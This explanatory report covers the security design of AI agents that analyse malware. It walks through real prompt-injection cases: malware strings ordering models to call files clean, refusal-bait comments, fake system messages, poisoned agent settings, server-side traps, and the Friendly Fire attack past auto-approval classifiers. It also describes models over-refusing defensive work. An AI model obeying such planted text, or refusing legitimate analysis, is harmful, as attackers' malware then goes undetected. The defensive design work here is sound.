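# Security design of AI agents that process malware and other hostile input

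## What a security agent is and why its input is hostile

A security agent is an AI system that does part of a security analyst's work, such as analyzing malware, sorting alerts, reviewing code from strangers or probing servers for weaknesses. Like other AI agents, it uses a language model that works in a loop, choosing tool calls and reading their results until it has finished a task. The software around the model, called the agent framework, supplies the loop, tools, permissions, memory and logs.

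A security agent differs from other AI agents in what it reads. It reads samples, meaning the files, scripts, logs or web responses under analysis, whereas an assistant that drafts letters or fixes code reads mostly what colleagues and customers have written. A careful defender assumes that an adversary wrote the sample, possibly with an AI reader in mind.

### The agent loop and its tools

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the loop in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Most other agents follow similar steps. The framework assembles a prompt from the operator's standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request. The model receives this prompt as tokens, which are numbers that represent pieces of text, and replies with more tokens. If the reply is a final answer, the loop ends. If it is a request for a tool call, the framework runs the tool, appends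 the output to the prompt and queries the model again. One task can take hundreds of rounds. The text available to the model at any moment is its context, where tool output accumulates alongside the operator's instructions.

The model writes requests for tool calls but relies on ordinary software to run them. A defender can therefore put a tool mediator between the model and that software to check each call and allow or refuse it. The mediator runs outside the model.

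Many tools now connect to agents through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic's *Introducing the Model Context Protocol* describes as an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside data. The project's release notes (Model Context Protocol, 2026) report close to half a billion downloads a month of its main software kits. The owner of a tool runs an MCP server, and the agent framework connects to it as a client. A tool call is a short structured message with the tool's name and its arguments. According to the same release notes, since the July 2026 version the name also appears in a header, so a gateway can authorise the call without parsing the rest. Malware analysts also use MCP. *AI-Assisted Malware Analysis Tips* (Zeltser, 2026) lists integrations for a debugger, Windows activity logs and Ghidra, a program that turns machine code back into something like source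 code.

Connecting a tool in this way does not sandbox it. Bolin notes that the Codex sandbox covers only the built-in shell tool, and that MCP tools must enforce their own limits. Someone who adds a decompiler to a general-purpose framework may easily assume that the framework sandboxes it.

### One attachment, from arrival to verdict

A company's mail filter might set aside 1,000 suspicious attachments a day and hand them to an agent for triage, a quick first sort into samples to drop, block or investigate. Microsoft has said that 90% of the emails users report as phishing are harmless, and that an analyst can need up to 30 minutes to establish this, according to Petri's *Microsoft Defender XDR Gets New AI Features to Enhance SOC Operations* (2025). If the same figures held for the attachments, 900 of them would be harmless and clearing those by hand could take up to 450 hours a day, so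 companies have good reason to want an agent for this work.

Suppose that one of the thousand is a zip archive containing a program disguised as an invoice. The agent computes the file's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, and looks it up with a threat-intelligence service, which keeps records of known malicious files and the groups behind them. If the service already has a record of the file, this is the approach that takes the least work. *Automated Malware Triage and Analysis with Google Agentic Threat Intelligence* (Rozmann and Kapellmann Zafra, 2026) recommends it for samples already in Google's database.

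An unknown file needs static analysis, which means examining it without running it. The agent unpacks the archive and extracts strings, which are readable text inside the program such as web addresses and error messages. It also uses a decompiler to reconstruct the code. This is often not enough, because malware authors scramble their code, and the program unscrambles it only when it runs.

The agent detonates the sample, which means it runs the program on purpose in an isolated machine and observes what it does. The machine is a sandbox, an environment that limits which files, networks and processes the code inside can reach. The rules on which outside addresses the code may contact are called egress control. Detonation is older than language models. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 SC-44* reproduces a US government security control on "detonation chambers", in which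 organisations open email attachments to identify malicious code quickly. With an AI agent, users can confuse reading a file with running it. In Google's product, uploading a file "as context" only gives the model the file's text, while the option to analyse the file executes it in a sandbox.

The agent then reaches a verdict on the sample: benign, suspicious, malicious or undecided. It writes a ticket for the human analysts and can quarantine the mail or release it to the recipient.

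Commercial products already act on their own verdicts. According to Microsoft's documentation, its Security Alert Triage Agent examines mail that users have reported. If it classifies an alert as a false alarm, it closes the alert itself. A human can still overturn that decision, but the agent leaves an incident open for an analyst only when it classifies the threat as real.

### Instructions and data in one context

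The agent's context now contains the operator's instructions alongside strings, decompiled code and logs whose content the sample's author influenced. The model has no reliable internal mechanism for keeping the two separate.

Prompt injection looks similar to SQL injection, in which an attacker types text into a web form and the database runs it as a command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with parameterised queries, which pass the command and the user's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models may never get an equivalent fix. A model has no separate channel for commands and predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it.

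Developers label the parts of the context with tags that mark text as coming from the operator, the user or a tool, and they train models to give tool output no authority. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether these labels survive inside the model. They trained simple classifiers on a model's internal activity, using identical passages in different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then put a whole conversation, including some of the model's own reasoning, inside user tags. The classifier still gave the reasoning passages an average probability of 85% of being the model's own thoughts, because their style outweighed their label. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the measured role confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

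Prompt injection exploits this weakness by placing text in the material a model reads, which the model then obeys as if it came from its user or operator. The injection is indirect when the text arrives through a file, web page or tool result, so the attacker needs no access to the agent. In a harmless example from David C, a company asks a model to score CVs against a job description, and one candidate has hidden a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. If the model complies, it has treated the candidate's data as an instruction. Xu, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) call this failure "instruction boundary collapse" in *LLM agents security duality*.

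Training has made models much harder to fool in this way. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's stated goal. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic reported in mid-2026 that Claude Opus 5 had a rate of zero across 129 browser scenarios and 2.0% on a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, in which attackers had 15 attempts. In September Anthropic called a later model, Mythos 5.1, its most robust yet on an external benchmark of indirect injection.

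These results may be good enough for many office uses, but they are less reassuring for the mail agent. Someone who mails out malware can easily send fifteen variants, and at a rate of 2.0%, about one in fifty such senders would succeed. Neither result comes from malware analysis, so the true rate for text buried in decompiled code could be higher or lower.

### How malware analysis differs from office work

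An assistant that browses the web occasionally encounters hostile text. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for known injection phrases, checked the matches and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. The true rate is probably higher, because a keyword search misses unfamiliar wording, but it would have to be far higher for an ordinary assistant to encounter injections daily.

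The mail agent's job is to process hostile input. Perhaps 900 of its 1,000 attachments are innocent, but it cannot identify them without examining them all. Some real malware already contains text addressed to AI analysts, so the designer has to treat every file as if it might contain such text.

The agent also cannot decline hostile input. An office assistant can close a suspicious web page and carry on with its task, but a malware agent that will not read a suspicious file has failed at its task. Model providers' safeguards against misuse make this harder because they can misclassify defensive work as an attack. Zeltser advises analysts on what to do when such safeguards halt the agent. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* (June 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 refused nearly all of the biology and cybersecurity questions from Vals AI, a benchmarking company. A framework that records a refusal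 as "nothing found" would let the attacker's malware go undetected.

The agent also needs to run code, often the attacker's. This weakens many existing guardrails, which use patterns, classifiers or a second model to check what enters or leaves the model. Rahul Dev T Y and Nath (2026), in *Toward Secure AI-Powered Penetration Testing Agents*, point out that developers designed guardrails for chatbots, assuming that a human supervises, the input comes from a trusted source and the output is only text. Their paper is about agents that attack systems with the owner's permission, but a malware agent that works unsupervised on strangers' attachments breaks the same assumptions.

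The most important difference for design is probably what the attacker wants. An attacker who targets an office assistant usually needs it to take an action that the user never asked for, such as making a payment or leaking a document. The mail agent only has to give a wrong answer. If it concludes that the false invoice is benign, it releases the mail with its own legitimate permissions, and no control on forbidden actions will trigger.

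Experiments by Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Binaries Talk Back*, show that preventing unsafe actions and preventing false conclusions are separate problems. With no controls in place, two models that analysed doctored programs proposed a planted unsafe action in 35 of 40 cases. Presenting the program's content strictly as data cut this to 15, and a tool mediator refused all 15 while allowing every legitimate request. A separate check on whether each claim in a report had enough evidence accepted 23 of 40 false claims. Several tools had displayed the same planted material, and the check counted each display as new support because it lacked provenance, the record of where a piece of evidence came from and who controlled its content. This kind of attack need not contain any instructions, so a filter that looks for them may miss it.

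### What the mail agent holds

An attacker who gains influence over the mail agent can go after several things besides the verdict on a single file:

- The power to release and quarantine mail. Release delivers the malware. Quarantine is useful too, for instance to hold back a genuine warning.
- The tickets. Analysts act on them, and an invented detail could lead them to block a legitimate supplier's domain.
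- Other people's mail. Microsoft's product needs permission to read email content and to manage alerts, and the mail agent needs much the same.
- Credentials for the mail system, the ticket system, the threat-intelligence service and the model provider.
- The attachments themselves. Many of the innocent ones are real contracts and invoices, which the agent could expose by uploading them to a public scanning service.
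- The analysis machine, which runs hostile code by design and has at least some network connection.
- Memory and logs. An agent that stores lessons from past cases can carry one planted falsehood into tomorrow's thousand files.
- Time and money. Zeltser suggests a cap on run time, since an agent can retry a failing approach for hours, and a sample built to waste effort would delay the rest of the queue.

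### Five areas of design

David C recommends treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that outsiders can manipulate into using its privileges on their behalf. The main protection should then come from ordinary software that limits what the model can do. David C also cites a rule of thumb from the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model processing a party's text should have no more privileges than that party. Taken literally, the rule would stop the mail agent from doing its job, because a stranger who sends an attachment should not be able to release it from quarantine. Some separation between reading the sample and acting on the result therefore seems unavoidable.

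Five areas of design contribute to that protection, and each leaves something uncovered.

| Area | What it can stop | What it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Identity: the account and credentials the agent works under | A hijacked agent reaching systems that its own account cannot open | Misuse of the access that the account does have |
| Permissions: the tool calls that the mediator allows | Any call outside the rules, however persuasive the sample's text | An allowed call made for a bad reason, such as releasing mail after a false verdict |
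| Sandboxing: the walls around the sample and the tools | Hostile code spreading to company machines or contacting its owner | A false verdict, or a leak through a connection that the agent needs, such as the one to the model provider |
| Logging: the record of inputs, tool calls and results | A repeat of an attack, once staff have noticed the failed calls that often come before a successful one | Harm that happens before anyone reads the log |
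| Guardrails: checks on text entering and leaving the model | Familiar and clumsy injections | New wording, and false evidence that contains no instruction |

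## What attackers put in files to mislead the agent

Since at least mid-2025, researchers have found malware containing text written for AI analysts. These samples help designers write a threat model, which lists who might attack a system, what they want, what they control and what they could damage.

### Writing the threat model

For a security agent, it is more useful to sort attacks by the attacker's goal than by technique, such as hidden comments or fake system messages, because one technique can serve several goals and each goal needs its own defence. For example, a comment at the top of a script might order the model to call the file clean, or it might provoke the model into refusing to read further. The designer can counter the order by requiring evidence not written by the attacker, but must also keep unread files in quarantine in case the model refuses.

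Attackers who write for a security agent may want:

- a false benign verdict
- an aborted or refused analysis, which is as good as a benign verdict if the framework releases every file that the agent fails to condemn
- an exhausted budget, whether of tokens, time or analysts' attention
- code execution on the analyst's machine
- theft of credentials or case data

For each goal, the designer writes down where the attack could enter and which asset it would reach. An attack on the mail agent can enter through any content the sender controls that reaches the agent's context. This includes an attachment's visible text and file name, the folders inside an archive and the function names inside a program. If the agent detonates the program, the sender also controls what the program prints and, by running a server for it to contact, what it downloads. The sender does not control the operator's instructions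 or the mail server's own record of which machine delivered the message.

It seems safest for the designer to assume that attackers can test their files before sending them. Anyone can buy access to the main commercial models and adjust a file until it fools them, so the defender would see only the version that worked.

### Orders to report a clean file

The most direct approach is to order the model to report that the file is harmless. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a Windows program whose author called it Skynet. Someone in the Netherlands uploaded it anonymously to VirusTotal, a public service that scans files, in early June 2025. The author had included a string instructing any model that reads the code to forget its instructions, behave like a calculator and reply that it has detected no malware. Check Point gave the code to two OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4.1, and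 both ignored the order and continued the analysis.

Skynet looks like an experiment. It sets up resources it never uses, and it prints the data it collects instead of sending it anywhere. Check Point names no group behind it and could only guess at the author's motives. The program also checks whether it is running in a virtual machine, a much older way to hinder detonation. An agent that detonates the file because its code is hard to read could therefore meet a second obstacle.

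A package on npm, the public registry of JavaScript code, contained a similar message. The package posed as an add-on for a popular code checker and included an unused string stating that the code was legitimate. According to The Hacker News (2025), a user uploaded the package in February 2024, and by December 2025 it had 18,988 downloads. The download count does not show whether the string misled any AI scanner. Koi Security, which discovered the package, reports that its scanner flagged the file because of the string.

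By June 2026, a large criminal campaign was using such instructions. Shai-Hulud is a worm, a self-spreading program that steals programmers' credentials and uses them to publish infected versions of their packages. Researchers call some of its later waves Miasma and Hades. StepSecurity (2026) describes the Hades version found on 8 June in ensmallen, a machine-learning package on PyPI, the public registry for Python packages. The main malicious file begins with plain-text instructions for a model to ignore the scrambled code below, classify the package as clean and write a reassuring report. StepSecurity warns that this could mislead a scanner that passes raw text to a model, but does not base the warning on a test.

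Socket's *Mini Shai-Hulud, Miasma, and Hades Worms Target Bioinformatics and MCP Developers* covers some of the same packages but describes the opening text as fake system instructions mixed with material likely to make a model refuse. The two companies may have examined different variants, since Zscaler's *Shai-Hulud Campaign Evolution* (2026) lists two versions of the file. One block of text could also serve both purposes. The mail agent has to withstand the text described in either account, so its designer does not need to settle which is right.

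The Hacker News (2026) reported 37 malicious files across 19 Python packages in the first Hades wave. Socket then found 23 more and put the total for the wider campaign at 471 files, though many of those may contain no text aimed at AI systems.

Nobody can say with confidence who was responsible for Hades. Zscaler links the early waves to a group called TeamPCP, but on 12 May 2026 that group published the worm's complete source code and reportedly offered a $1,000 prize for the largest attack built with it. Matching code is therefore no longer good evidence of TeamPCP's involvement, and a threat model should not assume that only a few skilled groups can use these techniques.

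### Text that stops the analysis

In *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, Cohen (2026), a researcher at the software security company JFrog, tested a Shai-Hulud file that opens with English text about classified weapons documents. The text resembles requests that models refuse, and is not written to obtain a verdict. Cohen gave the file to several models in the ways people normally use them: through chatbots, through an API, inside the coding agent Claude Code and on a local machine.

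Claude refused in every setup. Gemini refused through its API, but its chatbot detected the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and pointed out both the planted text and the malicious code. In the blocked cases, Cohen could see the answer as it was being generated, and it had already identified the suspicious code when a separate safety layer replaced it with a refusal. A more capable model would not solve this problem, because the model was already analyzing the file correctly.

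This is the clearest documented success among the cases, but Cohen tested only one file, does not report the number of trials, and expects the results to change as providers adjust their safeguards. The test also took place in a laboratory, so it does not show that the file got past any company's scanner. That would happen only if the framework around the model treated a refusal as a pass.

The Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 has tried the same approach on a real target. ESET's *GuardBreaker* (September 2026) examines a script the group used early in an attack in Ukraine. A comment in the script asks for guidance on building a nuclear weapon. Comments don't affect how a script runs, so the request can only influence a reader of the code. A model that refuses to continue at that point might never reach the lines that download the group's malware.

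ESET describes GuardBreaker as an attempt, and takes it as a sign that the group expected its target's defences to include AI. The group's malware had already checked for analysis programs such as IDA, which human analysts use to read machine code. This may be the case closest to the mail agent's work, since a script like this could easily arrive as an attachment.

SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (June 2026) describes a more elaborate method, found in a Mac backdoor uploaded to VirusTotal in May. SentinelLABS attributes the backdoor with high confidence to a cluster of activity aligned with North Korea. The backdoor contains a 3.5 KB block of text with 38 fake system messages. Some report an expired session token, exhausted memory or a full disk, and others warn of injection vulnerabilities. The block imitates the markers that an analysis framework might place around a sample, so the model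 may take the messages for the framework's own. An agent that treated them as real might abort the analysis, cut it short or refuse to continue.

These messages give the model false facts about its own session instead of an order like the one in Skynet, so a filter that searches for familiar commands could easily miss them. In role-confusion experiments by Ye and colleagues, the style of a passage outweighed its label, which suggests that imitation might also persuade a model more readily than an open order. But SentinelLABS does not report trying the text on a model, so its effect is unknown. The framework can measure its own memory and disk space, so as a simple precaution, the designer can let only the framework decide that a session has failed.

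SentinelLABS also mentions that the leaked Shai-Hulud code contains a string intended to stop Claude Code from analysing it. Anyone who reuses the code may copy the string too.

### Files that use up the budget

Every model's context holds a limited amount of text, and an attacker can try to fill it with junk. ESET describes an npm package whose main file repeats a short stock phrase tens of thousands of times before the malicious script begins. Socket, which found the package, reports that it also contained prompt injection, scrambled code, and comments meant to trigger safety refusals. The attacker seems to have been testing several methods at once.

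If each repetition takes about five tokens, 40,000 of them come to 200,000 tokens. The processing cost is probably a smaller concern than how the framework handles a file that is too long. Many programs cut off the end. The model would then analyse only the harmless part and could truthfully report finding nothing. ESET warns of the same outcome with oddly structured files, which a tool might truncate or read only in part. The mail agent's framework should therefore record how much of each file the model has read.

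An attacker can also waste analysts' time. ESET suggests that a file could steer an agent towards actions that need human review, which would delay everything else. Suppose the mail agent passes every refused file to a person, and someone sends it 100 attachments designed to cause refusals. At Microsoft's upper figure of 30 minutes each, analysts would need up to 50 hours to review them, and a real attack could arrive in the meantime. Grouping near-identical files, so that a person reviews only one from each group, would save much of this time.

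### Files that run code and steal credentials

Many code editors and coding agents run setup commands that they find in a project's folder, which is dangerous when the folder came from a stranger. Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) analysed the leaked Shai-Hulud worm and found that it adds such commands to its victims' projects. The editor VS Code runs one when a programmer opens the folder, and Claude Code runs another when a session starts. The attacker does not have to fool a model, because the software around the model runs the command.

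The Hades version goes further and, according to StepSecurity, searches for the configuration files of 14 AI tools, including Codex, Gemini and Copilot, and plants instructions or commands in them. Zscaler reports that on 5 June 2026 an attacker used a stolen contributor account to add four such files to a Microsoft project, and that GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in response. The technique is still in use. *Shai-Hulud Descendant Surfaces in Malicious Ruby Gem That Steals Credentials* (Pandya, 2026) describes a Ruby package from November that also poisons AI coding tools.

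These attacks targeted programmers, but they would work just as well on a malware analyst who opened the same folder with the same software. If a designer builds the mail agent on a general-purpose coding agent and starts it in the folder where it has just unpacked an attachment, the coding agent may load the attacker's settings as if they were the user's own. Zscaler advises reviewing such configuration files as strictly as source code. A malware-analysis agent should go further and never load settings from a sample.

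Datadog Security Labs found that once the worm runs, it searches more than 100 locations for credentials, including the settings of Claude and of MCP tools, and copies every environment variable. Programs often keep passwords and keys there, including the key for the model provider. If the mail agent detonated the worm on the machine where its own framework runs, the worm would probably steal that key within seconds.

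An attacker can also use an AI assistant to steal data. Endor Labs describes npm malware that collects five kinds of credentials by reading files and environment variables. To get the sixth kind, credentials for cloud services and remote logins, it uses prompt injection through MCP to make the programmer's assistant provide them. The reported thefts involve credentials, not analysts' case files, but an agent that can read other people's mail could leak that mail in the same way.

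The worm also complicates the response to a theft. It installs a background program that checks every minute whether a stolen GitHub token still works and deletes the contents of the user's home folder if the owner has revoked it. A defender should therefore disconnect an infected machine before revoking anything. The risk of deletion is also a good reason to build a disposable analysis machine, because it matters less on a machine that holds no tokens and nothing worth keeping.

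### What the cases establish

A North Korea-aligned cluster, a Russia-aligned group and whoever launched Hades have all put text for AI readers into working malware, which leaves little doubt about their intent to mislead AI agents. The methods vary enough that a defence against one cannot be expected to stop the rest.

These cases do not provide a success rate, because Check Point's failed injection and Cohen's successful one each involved a single file, and the models differed. They also do not show how common injections are, because the researchers did not report how many ordinary samples they examined for each one they wrote about. Publication probably distorts the picture in both directions. Security companies like to report novelties, which makes the technique look more common than it is, but researchers may never notice a file that gets a benign verdict.

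This means nobody can say how many of the 100 or so malicious attachments the mail agent handles each day will contain text written for an AI. The designer can manage without that number. Adding a paragraph to a file takes an attacker almost no effort, so any method that works is likely to spread. Later versions may also be better written than Skynet's. Researchers have already used genetic search, a form of automated trial and error, to attack agents that work with Ghidra.

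Older detection methods still work against these files. Socket notes that the text at the top of the Hades file does not affect rules that match known patterns, tools that unscramble code or checks on a program's behaviour. The text is mainly a danger where a language model reads the sample first and nothing else checks its conclusion.

### Hostile servers

Agents that probe servers for weaknesses also read what an adversary has written, since whoever runs the server controls its replies. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) introduces Mantis, which uses this control to defend a server against attacking agents.

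Mantis places decoys beside the real services, including a file server that allows anonymous login and a web login page with an obvious SQL injection flaw. Both resemble the easy targets in public hacking exercises, which language models have learned a lot about in training. Mantis sends its prompt injection only after an agent has exploited a decoy, which helps confirm that the visitor is hostile. Pasquini and colleagues also observed that an agent is easier to steer once it has made some progress towards its goal. Formatting hides the injected text from a human looking at the same reply.

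The defender can use the text for a "counterstrike" or a "tarpit". A counterstrike gets the agent to open a remote-control connection from its own machine, which gives the defender access to the attacker's computer. A tarpit draws the agent into an endless series of pointless steps, with as much text as possible to process, to waste the attacker's time and money.

Pasquini and colleagues tested Mantis in isolated environments against agents running on GPT-4, GPT-4o and two Claude 3.5 models. They counted a success only if the agent failed to break in and Mantis achieved its objective. Mantis succeeded in more than 95% of cases.

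Mantis was a defence, but a criminal could set the same trap for a company's own testing agent. The 95% figure probably overstates the risk today, because the models tested are now two years old. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5 resist injection much better, but Anthropic's reported tests of that model did not involve an agent halfway through a break-in, so they don't show how often Mantis would succeed now.

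Santos-Grueiro's experiments with a tool mediator suggest that controls outside the model offer stronger protection. A mediator that forbids remote-control connections would block the counterstrike even if a file had misled the agent. It would not prevent the tarpit, where each step looks harmless, so the agent also needs a step limit.

The mail agent could also receive misleading text from an attacker's server. When the agent runs an attachment in a sandbox, the attachment may contact that server, and the reply goes into the log that the agent reads. Because the server can send different replies to different visitors, the attacker could send the misleading text only to machines that look like an analyst's.

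### The mail agent's threat table

The table shows which design area must provide the main defense against each threat. Guardrails can reduce the number of attacks that reach the model, but they are not the main defense in any row. A filter might catch an instruction as clumsy as Skynet's but miss the fake messages in macOS.Gaslight. In Cohen's test, the attacker used a guardrail to block the analysis.

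| Attacker's goal | Entry point | Asset | Design area that must answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A benign verdict on the false invoice | Strings, comments, file names, or output during detonation | The power to release mail | Permissions: the mediator releases a file only on evidence that the sender did not write |
| An aborted or refused analysis | Forbidden requests or fake system messages in the file | The quarantine, if unread files can leave it | Permissions: a file without a completed verdict stays in quarantine |
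| An exhausted budget | Padded files, or many files that need human review | Tokens, queue time and analysts' hours | Permissions: the framework limits time, tokens and steps for each file |
| Code execution outside the sandbox | Settings files in an archive, or the detonated program | The analysis machine and the network beyond it | Sandboxing: the agent's framework runs on a separate machine from the sample |
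| Theft of credentials | The detonated program, or text that asks the agent to fetch a key | Keys for the mail, ticket, threat-intelligence and model services | Identity: short-lived keys with narrow access, stored where the sample cannot reach them |
| Theft of case data | Text that persuades the agent to send or upload something | Other people's mail and innocent attachments | Sandboxing: egress control allows only the addresses that the task needs |
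| Wrong verdicts on later files | False statements that the agent saves as lessons | The agent's memory | Logging: each stored lesson carries its provenance, so staff can trace and remove it |

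## Choosing between a general-purpose and a purpose-built framework

The designer of the mail agent can adapt a general-purpose framework or start from one built for security work. General-purpose frameworks offer a mature agent loop and frequent updates, but their developers chose the default settings for programmers who mostly trust the files they work with. Security frameworks come with the right tools, but those tools do not make the agent more resistant to the hostile input they read.

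### What the frameworks supply

Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are finished coding agents that a user can install and use right away. Microsoft Agent Framework is a library for building agents, so programmers make most of the decisions about accounts, tools and isolation themselves. This is more work, but the agent has no shell unless they give it one.

Frameworks for security work vary widely. CAI, from Alias Robotics, carries out penetration tests, which are authorised attacks on a system to find its weaknesses. In their survey, Rahul Dev T Y and Nath describe it as a set of specialised agents that can use many models, plug-ins and MCP tools. They warn that splitting work among agents gives attackers new routes, because one misled agent can mislead the rest. CAI's own developers have hijacked it with text from a hostile server. Other penetration-testing agents in the survey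 differ on basic safeguards. ARACNE connects a single model directly to a terminal, while PentestGPT has a person check each action before it runs.

The REMnux tool server lets a model use the programs in REMnux, a version of Linux for malware analysts, through MCP. The agent loop has to come from other software. If an analyst uses a coding agent for this, the agent handling the malware has default permissions meant for programming.

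### Project Ire

Project Ire is probably the published system most similar to the mail agent. According to Microsoft's August 2025 announcement, the prototype receives a program with no information about its origin and decides whether it is malicious. Ordinary tools first identify the file's type and structure. Ghidra and a similar program, angr, then map the order in which parts of the code can run, and the model works through the important functions one at a time. The model can also call several decompilers, search documentation and use sandboxes that examine a running program's memory.

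Each result goes into a log that Microsoft calls a chain of evidence. Before the system gives its verdict, it can call a validator, which compares the claims in the report with that log and draws on statements from human reverse engineers.

Microsoft measured the system's precision (the share of flagged files that were malicious) and recall (the share of malicious files that it flagged). On a collection of Windows drivers, precision was 0.98 and recall was 0.83. On nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's automated systems had failed to classify and that were waiting for human experts, precision was 0.89, but recall fell to 0.26.

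If the mail agent's 100 malicious attachments were as hard to detect as those files, an agent this good would flag 26, miss 74 and raise about three false alarms. Most mailed malware is probably easier to detect, but a framework that released every unflagged attachment would still rely on a recall rate that depends heavily on the difficulty of the files.

Microsoft did not report how Project Ire handles text written for AI readers. Unless the log records where each piece of evidence came from, the validator could count repeated planted material as new evidence, like the evidence check in Santos-Grueiro's experiments. Microsoft developed Project Ire for its own Defender teams, so most designers can copy its structure but cannot install it.

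### The defaults compared

The table lists the default settings for new users of Claude Code and Codex, and what Microsoft has published about Project Ire.

| Area | Claude Code | Codex | Project Ire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Runs under the user's own account | Runs under the user's own account; the cloud version removes configured secrets before the agent starts | Not published |
| Permissions | A classifier approves commands in interactive sessions; unattended runs refuse any call that needs approval | Runs commands in a version-controlled project folder freely; asks before using the network or writing elsewhere | Not published |
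| Sandboxing | Off; when on, covers shell commands only | On; no network, and writes only to the project and temporary folders | Sandboxes for the sample; isolation of the agent itself not published |
| Logging | Session transcripts on the local disk | Session transcripts on the local disk; export to a central log is off | Chain of evidence behind each verdict |
| Guardrails | A probe scans tool results for injections | The user reviews requests to leave the sandbox; a reviewing model is optional | Validator checks the report against the log; input filtering not published |

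Codex starts closer to what a malware analyst needs. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the operating system enforces Codex's sandbox, so a misled model cannot override the limits. Claude Code's sandbox is weaker even when a user has turned it on. Anthropic documents that it does not cover the file tools, MCP servers or hooks (commands that the framework runs automatically at set points). If a missing component prevents the sandbox from starting, Claude Code by default runs the commands unsandboxed.

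The mail agent runs unattended, and the defaults for unattended sessions have changed recently. Since version 2.1.302, a Claude Code session started by a script refuses any action that would normally need a person's approval. Anthropic notes that in earlier versions, such a session could start with the classifier deciding approvals if the session did not fetch certain settings from Anthropic, for example because a company had turned off telemetry. A company that turned off telemetry to protect its mail could therefore have let a model approve actions without intending to.

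### How auto mode approves a command

In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier, which is a second language model, replaces the person who would otherwise approve commands. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, Claude Code first applies fixed permission rules, then allows file reads, and edits inside the working folder, without further review. It sends most other actions, including most shell commands, to the classifier.

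The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, with a bias towards blocking. If the result is to block, it checks the action again with step-by-step reasoning. Its input includes the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tool results. Anthropic removed these so that neither the agent nor a hostile file could influence the classifier with arguments. A separate probe scans tool results for prompt injections and, if it finds any, adds a warning before the agent reads the results.

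In Anthropic's tests, the full process blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had tried something dangerous that the user had not authorised. Anthropic tuned the classifier mainly for overeager agents and honest mistakes, the usual problems in programming. These results don't measure how well it handles files made by an attacker.

Auto mode's classifier also trusts the working folder and the online repositories linked to it when the session starts. This makes sense for programmers working on their own code, but if an analyst unpacks a stranger's archive and starts Claude Code inside it, the trusted folder contains the sample.

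The classifier that reviews the agent also reads CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions that a project can include for the agent. Anthropic makes the classifier ignore auto-mode rules in a project's settings, because whoever wrote a downloaded project could otherwise set the agent's permissions. But an attacker can still include a CLAUDE.md in a sample to give instructions to both the agent and the classifier.

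### How Auto-review approves a command

Codex's equivalent relies more on the sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second agent examines requests to cross a sandbox boundary, such as using the network or writing outside the project, but commands that the sandbox already permits run without review.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the proportions with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI: 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The reviewer also refused 99.3% of artificial injection attacks that tried to run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. But testers found ways to mislead it, and Trębacz and colleagues do not expect such systems ever to give firm guarantees. Unlike Claude Code's classifier, the reviewer can see tool output, so an attacker may be able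 to address it directly through a hostile file.

This assumes that the sandbox is tight enough for whatever the folder contains. Codex recommends its freer mode for folders with version control (the system programmers use to track changes) and read-only mode for others. Version control is a fair sign that someone is developing software, but it doesn't show who wrote the code. A hostile library copied from a public site has it too, and an attacker could probably include the necessary hidden folder in an archive.

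### Friendly Fire

On 8 July 2026 the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, published an attack called Friendly Fire that exploits these arrangements. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf added a few files to a copy of geopy, a Python library for looking up map coordinates, and asked a coding agent to test its security. The agent ran a malicious program hidden among the files, which let the attacker run code on the user's machine.

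The attack worked against two products:

- Claude Code in auto mode, in versions 2.1.116, 2.1.196, 2.1.198 and 2.1.199, with the models Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8
- Codex in auto-review mode, in version 0.142.4, with GPT-5.5

Milanov and Khlaaf added no plug-ins, MCP servers or special settings. They wrote the attack for Sonnet 4.6, and it worked unchanged on the other three models.

The library's README recommended running a script as a routine security check. The script mentioned well-known code-checking tools but also launched a malicious program. Harmless code next to the program appeared to be its source. The agent read the README, examined the script and the program, judged them safe and ran them.

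A plain documentation file was enough for the attack because the README gave no suspicious order, only advice that fitted the user's own request. Claude Code had stopped a cruder injection, in which the maintainer of another library told agents to delete its code. An agent asked for security testing had good reason to run a security checker, and a classifier that compares actions with the user's wishes was unlikely to block it. Claude Code's classifier would not have received the README, only a request for a security test followed by a command to run one. Projects' settings files, which earlier attacks used, cause Claude Code to ask whether the user trusts the folder, but a README does not trigger that question.

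In some runs, Sonnet 5 recognised that the program and its supposed source code did not belong to the original geopy. Opus 4.8 sometimes noticed that the program did not match the source code, but both models still ran it. A human malware analyst would probably have stopped after either discovery. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 directly whether the library contained prompt injections, both missed them.

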